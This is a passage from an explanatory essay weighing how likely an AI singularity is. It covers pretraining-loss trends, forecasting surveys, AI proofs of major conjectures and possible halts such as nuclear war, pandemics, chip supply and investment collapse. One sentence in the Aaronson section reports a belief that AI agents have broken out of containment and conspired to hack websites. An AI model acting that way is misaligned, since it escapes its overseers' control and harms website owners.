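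OpenAI's figures fit this account. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released four months apart. METR's fitted line falls by slightly less than that from late 2022 to February 2026. Pretraining at OpenAI therefore seems to have progressed very little for almost three years after GPT-4, so seven times that rate is less impressive than it sounds.

AI as a whole kept improving during those years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and o3 scored 149, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that models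 anyone can download also become more capable when loss is held constant, about half as fast as the best downloadable models improve overall. Speeding up pretraining sevenfold therefore does not speed up AI as a whole by the same factor.

Broader measures have not jumped in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a research note that METR published on December 5. METR's researchers observe that OpenAI's loss breaks with the earlier trend but that Epoch AI's index and METR's own do not. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which could hide the improvement from the indexes.

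In a self-sustaining loop, unlike a single jump, each equal improvement would arrive sooner than the last, even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. METR's fit consists of two straight lines with one bend, and the second line covers less than a year, so it cannot distinguish a loop from a company catching up. The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027, when Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable. If OpenAI has been catching up on a backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

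Loss adjusted for training compute would be a better test than loss alone, because it would separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that more efficient use of computing appears to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, the software term in the growth model is rising quickly. It would take several more generations of models to establish whether it is rising because AI is doing the research, and whether each improvement is making the next one come sooner.

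## How likely it is, by forecasts and by the evidence so far

Nobody yet knows whether AI can sustain its own improvement, so any probability for a singularity has to combine that uncertain step with others that have better support. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, did this with three claims based on Vinge's paper:

- **A:** Within 100 years, people will build computers of at least human intelligence.
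- **B:** Those computers will rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** This will transform the world beyond recognition.

### From steps to a probability

C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Someone who finds each of the three claims likely might give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to about 50 percent. Someone undecided about all three might give each 0.5, for a result of 12.5 percent.

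Nielsen, a physicist, asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could hold, given that people are usually too sure of themselves. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Nielsen thought that giving A a probability of 1 percent would require an insight into human thought that nobody has, and that 99 percent would be equally overconfident. He allowed 10 to 90 percent for A, the same for B given A, and 20 to 90 percent for C given B. Multiplying these gives a range of 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent. For people with more moderate views, he suggested roughly 1 to 50 percent.

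These limits are Nielsen's own judgments, so the calculation can't show that a singularity is likely. It does show that anyone who puts the chance as low as one in 500 must be near the pessimistic limit on all three claims.

Claim A covers the first two steps of the four-step argument, and B covers the feedback. A singularity in the core sense requires only A and B, so its probability is 72 percent in the first example above and 25 percent in the second. Nielsen included the chance of a civilizational collapse in his estimate for A.

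Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation because, he argues, people who split a claim into steps tend to give each step too low a probability, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, or roughly 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

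One cause of the error is treating the steps as independent. Suppose that intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to engineer, and that each of Nielsen's three claims has a 90 percent chance of being true if it is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. Each claim alone has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the claims tend to be true together, so the correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent. Nielsen's formula gives this answer if each later probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true (0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89). Human-level AI would be evidence that intelligence is easy to engineer, and people often forget this when they estimate the later steps.

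A forecaster who leaves out a necessary step, such as building enough power plants, will instead get a probability that is too high.

### The record of past predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts agreed with one another no more than non-experts did, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

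Predicted waits should get shorter as the real date approaches, so a wait that stays at about 20 years suggests that the predictors had little information about the date. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon's, Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, while Vinge's range and Kurzweil's date remain open.

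Recent forecasts of specific achievements have erred in the other direction, underestimating AI's progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked experts and superforecasters whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance at 2.3 percent, and experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Experts had also given AI only a 21 percent chance of the result it achieved by June 2025 on a mathematics test, 25 percent on a general knowledge test and 44 percent on a reading test.

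These errors are not all in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts that overshot that year's results, and concludes that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much in response.

A harder question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median estimates of the chance were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. About 14 months after the survey, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

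The low figures are partly due to the prize's rules, under which a solution counts only when the Clay institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave a 2 percent chance for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Other participants doubted AI's ability to do the mathematics. One specialist wrote that the current generation of AI did not seem able to do creative mathematical work of this sort at all, and several thought that AI would need entirely new designs. The result was nearer than these participants thought, regardless of whether the Clay institute accepts it.

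People have tended to expect human-level AI too early and some specific achievements too late. One explanation for both errors is that passing a difficult test takes less general intelligence than people assume, so a machine can pass it years earlier than expected and still be far from doing everything a person can. Another explanation is that progress was slow for decades and has since become much faster. The recent surprises are strong evidence that human-level AI is near if the second explanation is right, but weak evidence if the first is.

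### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest surveys have asked AI researchers about human-level AI, defined in various ways. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Responses | Event | Date for a 50 percent chance |
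|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |

The date barely moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in one. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys.

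The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The date for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the 2116 date to show that experts are far more conservative than the heads of AI companies, but the 2047 date comes from the same survey, which can therefore be cited for either a short wait or a long one.

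The most detailed recent forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, which only has to match an average person.

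The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. After accounting for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, well within the 50-year horizon, which ends in 2076.

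None of these dates is for a singularity. The panel came closest to forecasting one when the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humankind, so level 10 is a fair substitute, though the scale measures only the size of the impact, not its cause. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Both groups had raised their expectations over the previous nine months. The most common expectation was still that AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity.

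Two of the older surveys also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. In the 2022 survey, the figures were 10 and 60 percent for machines vastly better than people at all professions. Multiplying the 2022 figures by the panel's 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100 gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by then followed by a singularity within two years, and a 48 percent chance if the singularity can take up to 30 years. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation mixes different people, years and definitions. But it suggests that people who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can give probabilities of a singularity that differ sixfold, depending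 on how fast they require the rise in intelligence to be.

Individual forecasters have often changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters, most of whom moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone in the group who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the same reversal, which came just as Wiblin finished explaining why people expected AGI to take longer. In October 2025, the prominent programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents slop and thought they needed another decade. If forecasts can move in both directions within 18 months, no single forecast deserves much weight, and forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have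 made it.

### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

People who work in AI expect faster progress than other people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with American adults. It found that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then.

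*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults were surveyed in August 2026. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied American economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1 percent. At those rates, the economy would double in about 13 years and about four and a half years, respectively. Even the staff's answers imply much slower growth than the doubling every few months that Hanson thought another change of era might bring.

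Staff at an AI company might be better forecasters because they have seen more of what its models can do, or worse ones because they chose to work there and would profit from its success. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do (step 2), and much less about what would follow from it. The researchers did not ask either group about a singularity.

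### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so its correctness does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic first released 17.4 million lines of it, then used Claude to cut them to 76,000.

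AI systems have proved many mathematical results. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that Aaronson explains in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n table. It states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both proofs establish this, but the minimum they prove is far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. Systems from two companies reached the result by the same day, so the ability is not limited to one model.

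In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems computers can't solve efficiently, even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found that the paper containing the proof cited irrelevant work, that its central construction was unlike anything in the field, and that it was so badly written that people needed AI to help them read it.

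These results are strong evidence for part of step 2. Finding a deep proof is among the hardest intellectual work people do, and a few years ago many experts thought machines were decades away from it. The results also bear on step 1, because they show that existing computers are powerful enough for this kind of thought, whatever the brain's computing power turns out to be. They do not bear on step 4, which involves wars, shortages and laws.

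They are weaker evidence for the rest of step 2, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so an AI system can fail hundreds of times and still succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one proof. Someone running a company or treating a patient usually gets one attempt and may not learn for months whether it was a mistake.

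Without such checks, small failure rates add up quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model that METR had tested as of May 2026 succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. If a project has ten such tasks in a row and nobody catches the errors, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 percent.

This helps to explain why the same systems can seem both brilliant and disappointing. In September, *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Wiblin reports that AI still struggles to run a business, but it is starting to manage longer tasks. One of the ten predictions scored in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was that AI would not play the video game *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old that year without special training.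 In May, a Claude model finished one version of the game after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June a newer one finished another version in about 50 hours. These results are also evidence for step 2, but of a different kind from the proofs, because a player must keep track of a goal over thousands of moves.

Step 3 depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like running a business, and it is partly like each. Programs either pass their tests or fail them, and developers can measure how well a new model predicts text, so machines can try many ideas and keep the best. But testing a training method may take weeks of expensive computing, and it is hard to tell which line of research will matter in two years. The proofs therefore make it more likely that AI can take over large parts of AI research, but they don't show that each improvement will bring the next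 one sooner.

### Aaronson in 2008 and in 2026

Few people have recorded a change of mind about the singularity as clearly as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, reviewed Kurzweil's book and gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the subject:

- **Easier questions come first.** Researchers could not yet answer much simpler questions on the way to human-level AI. Aaronson avoided working on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, for the same reason.
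- **Distant goals change.** The further away a goal is, the more likely it is that people will discover it was the wrong one.
- **Others were already working on it.** A few people should think about the singularity, just as a few should think about asteroid impacts, which leaves everyone else free for other work.
- **The Doomsday Argument.** If most civilizations grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live shortly before the end. Aaronson thought this should restrain anyone's optimism about the long-term future.
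- **Experience.** He had worked in AI as a student and saw exciting progress, but nothing close to matching what evolution had done.

He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He doubted that a singularity would happen before 2300.

Only the first and last of these reasons bear much on when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky answered them in the comments under the essay, arguing that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. A problem nobody can solve feels equally hard whether the solution is five years off or a hundred, he said, and powered flight seemed 50 years away or impossible when it was five years away. This is a good reply, but it weakens confident short forecasts as much as long ones.

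By September 2026, Aaronson had reversed his position. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that skeptics like him used to say there was no need to panic until AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium Prize Problems. He believes that these signs have now appeared, and objects to skeptics who name a new sign each time. In a passage that Tabarrok (2026) quotes on an economics blog, Aaronson writes that "the Singularity has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

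Two months later, the proof of VP≠VNP directly undermined his first reason from 2008. Researchers had long regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP, so it was the kind of easier question that nobody could answer in 2008. P versus NP remains a separate and harder problem.

Aaronson's test for whether a singularity has started is whether the news of recent weeks, sent back 20 years, would have looked like the beginning of one. The test is a fair way to hold skeptics to their word, and it shows that the events were extraordinary by the standards of 2006. But people in 2006 could have been wrong about what the beginning would look like and about what comes next, since solving famous problems does not require machines that improve themselves. Aaronson's evidence supports the loose sense of the word well, as it does step 2 of the argument for the core sense, but it supports the feedback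 less.

### The case for a long wait today

Skeptics in 2026 can no longer argue that machines are incapable of deep or original thought. Their best remaining argument is based on the uneven abilities of current AI. Machines have often mastered what people find hard before what people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. They have played chess better than any person since the late 1990s, but chess turned out to need very little of what makes people intelligent. Proving theorems may be a larger example of such a skill.

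On this view, AI still lacks skills whose results are hard to check, such as judging people, managing a project for a year or noticing that a plan has the wrong goal. A system can practice mathematics millions of times a day, but it must wait much longer to see the results of a business decision. If learning such skills requires long experience, faster chips will not help much, and human-level AI could still be many decades away. The experts' own figures allow for this, since they imply a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2065 or not at all this century.

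A forecast's success in predicting rapid progress is also a poor guide to whether it will be right about the final step. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. By mid-2026, three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were undecided or too early to grade.

This argument is much stronger against human-level AI than against a singularity. AI research relies heavily on programming and mathematics, the two fields in which AI has advanced most. As Chalmers pointed out, machines that are good at such work could build others with the skills they lack. To rule this out, a skeptic has to show that the hard-to-check parts of AI research, such as choosing which expensive experiments to run, will hold back the rest.

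## Events that could halt progress

Even if machines could do all the research, it would have to continue long enough to reach superintelligence, and step 4 of the argument assumes that nothing interrupts it. Chalmers calls the bad circumstances that could interrupt it "situational defeaters". They are either disasters, such as a world war, or shortages of resources, such as energy or money. Both could occur before human-level AI exists or between then and superintelligence, and the machines themselves might cause a disaster. Chalmers thinks a decision not to build such machines is a more likely obstacle, but he cannot rule out a catastrophe that ends technological progress entirely.

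### Vinge's futures without a singularity

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described several possible futures without the singularity he had predicted. He still considered it the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

All of Vinge's alternatives to a singularity begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody learns to write software that makes good use of faster hardware. Larger and larger software projects fail, and some have to be abandoned. Customers then stop paying for more powerful computers, so manufacturers slow development, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. In 2040, aging enthusiasts are still waiting for the singularity.

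Software that never works would be a failure of step 2, so this scenario only partly involves situational defeaters. The scenario also looks much less likely than it did in 2007, because software in 2026 can prove famous theorems. But the later events in the chain could still happen if AI works well but doesn't earn enough to pay for its computers.

Vinge saw three possible sequels:

- **A return to nuclear confrontation.** Environmental stress pushes countries back into the standoff of the Cold War. The weapons are used in a single "bad afternoon", survivors fall back to the Stone Age, and humanity slowly dies out.
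- **A golden age.** Population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and people live long, healthy lives in a peaceful civilization that lasts for thousands of years.
- **The wheel of time.** Civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, and archaeologists become heroes because they can find lost tools and techniques.

The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, reports that Vinge considered the third scenario the most probable. He reasoned that even the best planning cannot prevent every great disaster over thousands of years. It is therefore a weaker prediction for the next 50 or 100 years, when the annual chance of a disaster matters more.

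### From a yearly chance to a century

If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An event with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent therefore has about a 7 percent chance of happening within 75 years.

| Chance per year | Within 50 years | Within 75 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
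| 0.1% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.25% | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 53% | 63% |

The yearly chance of a disaster changes over time. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* makes this point about nuclear weapons: at 0.04 percent a year, the chance of their use before 2100 would be only one in 33, but at 1 percent a year, their use would be more likely than not. The date of the singularity also matters, because a disaster can prevent it only by happening first. At 0.25 percent a year, the chance of a disaster before 2050 is about 6 percent, so an early singularity would face much less of this risk than a late one.

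The effect of a disaster also depends on how long it sets progress back. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of experts implies a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, a ten-year setback would lower the chance of AGI by 2050 from 40 to about 22 percent, but the chance of AGI by 2075 only from about 66 to 60 percent. A hundred-year setback would rule out AGI before 2126.

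*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) quantifies this difference for AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work with robots, for less than $25 an hour. For each obstacle, the paper estimates the chance that it would keep such AI from arriving by 2043 and by 2100, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Obstacle | By 2043 | By 2100 |
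|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 5% |
| Severe economic depression | 5% | 2% |
| Failure to produce enough chips and electricity | 54% | 1% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the three disasters together have a 40 percent chance of preventing AGI by 2043 but only a 16 percent chance of preventing it by 2100. They reason that a war or pandemic could halt development for decades and still leave time to finish before the end of the century. They admit that these figures are guesses, and the figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce them substantially.

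### Nuclear war

A large nuclear war would destroy the cities, laboratories, factories and power grids that AI research depends on. Most of that research takes place in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. If those rates held for 100 years, the chance of such a catastrophe would be 22 percent by the experts' estimate and 5 percent by the superforecasters'.

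A catastrophe that killed ten million people would not necessarily hold back technology for long. The Second World War killed roughly 80 million, and engineers built the first electronic computers during it. A nuclear war that reduced the human population by at least a tenth would come closer to halting progress. In a tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of such a war by 2100 was 8 percent among 12 experts and 4 percent among 88 superforecasters, or about 0.11 and 0.05 percent a year.

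The superforecasters' yearly rate was thus about the same for 10 million deaths as for some 800 million, although the larger disaster must be less likely. This inconsistency may be partly because the two groups answered in different years, but it suggests that forecasts of such rare events can be several times too high or too low. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gives a higher figure, a 0.35 percent risk of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Its forecasters thought the yearly risk had been similar during the Cold War.

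An all-out nuclear war would probably come at the end of a chain of events. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) separates the step from conventional to nuclear war from the step between a limited nuclear war and an all-out one. Events early in the chain are much more likely. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Experts thought six policy measures would together halve the risk, but they gave one of these, a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, only a 15 percent chance of being built.

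Progress in AI may itself raise the risk of war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a country whose rival was about to build AGI might expect to lose its export markets and military standing, and so might attack first. If so, the yearly chance of war would rise as a singularity approached, and an average over the whole century would understate the risk in those years.

The length of the setback would depend on the size of the war. If the war destroyed a few cities, researchers elsewhere could carry on, and the delay might be only a few years. An all-out war among the United States, Russia and China could delay progress by decades, or cause the collapse that Vinge feared.

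### Pandemics

A pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact but kills or disables the people who run them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate about an 18 percent chance that within 20 years a natural pandemic will kill more than 1 percent of humanity, as the influenza of 1918 did. At that rate, about 1 percent a year, such a pandemic is more likely than not within a century. But the world economy recovered quickly after 1918, and the training compute of leading language models still grew about fivefold a year while COVID-19 killed many millions of people from 2020 on. A natural pandemic would therefore probably delay AI research by a few years at most.

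An engineered pandemic could be much worse, because its makers could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as rapid spread and a high death rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected several forecasts:

- A 2008 survey on global catastrophes gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100.
- About 30 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 gave a 3 percent chance of one that would kill at least 1 percent of humanity by 2050.
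- The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the chance of human extinction or a comparable loss from this cause within 100 years was 3 percent.

The first two forecasts each work out to about 0.1 percent a year. From these forecasts, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that there was a 2 to 6 percent chance of a severe engineered pandemic within 20 years. They lowered this range because some pandemics would come too late or do too little damage to delay AGI, then raised it because AI and cheaper biotechnology would make dangerous germs easier to design, and settled on 5 percent. AI could also speed up vaccine development, so its net effect on the risk is uncertain.

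### The supply of advanced chips

A war over Taiwan could interrupt AI progress even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Klingler-Vidra, in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, calls this a chokepoint for the world economy and compares it with the disruption of oil shipping in the Persian Gulf during the Iran war. An invasion could destroy the factories, and a blockade or sanctions could cut them off from customers and suppliers.

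If the experts are right that there is a 25 percent chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2030, it is far more likely than any of the catastrophes above. It is also easier to recover from. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* estimates that a new advanced factory costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to build, if skilled workers and equipment are available. Apart from TSMC, only Samsung and a few other companies know how to mass-produce leading chips.

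Governments and companies have begun to build chip factories elsewhere. Vision of Humanity reports that an American subsidy law has attracted more than $450 billion of private investment in over 90 chip projects. That would pay for about 22 advanced factories at $20 billion each, though many of the projects are not advanced factories.

If Taiwan were lost, researchers could keep using the chips already installed and improving their algorithms. If chip production stopped for five years and then resumed at its old level, the growth in computing power would run about five years late, and AI progress overall would be delayed by less than that. The delay would be longer if Taiwan's engineers were lost along with its factories, or if a wider war also damaged production in Japan, South Korea and the United States. Even a delay of ten or fifteen years would leave most of the time between now and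 2126.

### Electricity

Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they exhaust a resource such as energy. AI would run short of electricity first. Suppose the largest data center draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its demand doubles every year. After 12 years it would need more electricity than the world now generates, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts.

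Demand therefore can't keep growing at that rate for long, but this limits how fast progress can go more than how far. Power stations take years to build, but countries can keep building them. Chips also do more work per watt with each generation, and their efficiency could improve much further. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so one gigawatt could power 50 million brains. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines more intelligent than people, and those machines could also find new sources.

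Electricity may not be the tightest limit even now. In *Stratechery*'s "TSMC Risk", TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says his customers' customers, who run data centers, told him that they had begun arranging their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Planning that far ahead works only if companies can predict their demand, so a sudden surge could still leave them short of power. Such a shortage would last until new power stations and transmission lines were built, which takes years rather than decades.

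### A collapse of investment

Money could run short before electricity does. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five large technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that the cost was reducing their cash flow. When the article appeared at the end of October, investors were already worried about whether the spending would pay off.

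Share prices fell faster after the American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centers. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, ended the day more than 10 percent below its peak of 6 October. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, writes that investors expected the data center boom to end early. Share prices kept falling for weeks. The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4 percent on 25 November, according to the Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), and Nvidia's shares fell more than 7 percent on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

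Low share prices affect construction indirectly, by making it harder to raise money. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes the strain on smaller companies that build data centers and rent out the chips in them. Higher interest rates had already limited their borrowing. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, with the other 70 percent still going ahead.

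AI research has been through two slumps, which historians call AI winters. The first began in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI researchers had not delivered what they promised. Britain ended most of its support, and the American military also cut funding. The second began in 1987, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and lasted into the 1990s. Each slowed the field's growth for several years, but neither stopped it. Researchers kept developing neural networks through the second winter, and by the end of the 1990s banks were using them to read checks.

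During both AI winters, computers kept getting cheaper because customers outside AI paid for their development. That might not happen in a slump today, since AI has become one of the largest sources of demand for advanced chips. A collapse in AI spending could therefore slow hardware progress too, much as in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams.

A general depression could do more damage than a slump in one industry. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that American patent applications fell by more than 40 percent in the Great Depression and did not regain their peak until the 1960s, although inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s. They put the chance of another depression at about 0.5 percent a year and assume that half of depressions would delay AGI.

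The likely delay from a collapse in AI investment is easier to estimate than the chance of one. If spending on AI training fell by 80 percent and stayed there, while computing power per dollar kept growing 49 percent a year, researchers could afford the old amount of computing again after four years. From then on, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, so a thousandfold increase would take 17 years, compared with just over four at the recent fivefold annual growth. A severe and lasting collapse could therefore delay AI by one or two decades, which would make a forecast for 2035 wrong but affect one for 2126 much less.

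### Rebuilding after a collapse

A collapse of industrial civilization is the only single event likely to postpone a singularity beyond the next 100 years. The outcome would depend as much on what survived as on how many people died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one spared the knowledge and organization needed to rebuild.

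In 2019 and 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered a collapse so deep that people lose industry and farming and return to hunting and gathering. Farming would probably come back, since people invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age. The return of industry is less certain because the industrial revolution happened only once, and a single case cannot show how rare the necessary conditions are. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing. Others think 18th-century Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that encouraged invention.

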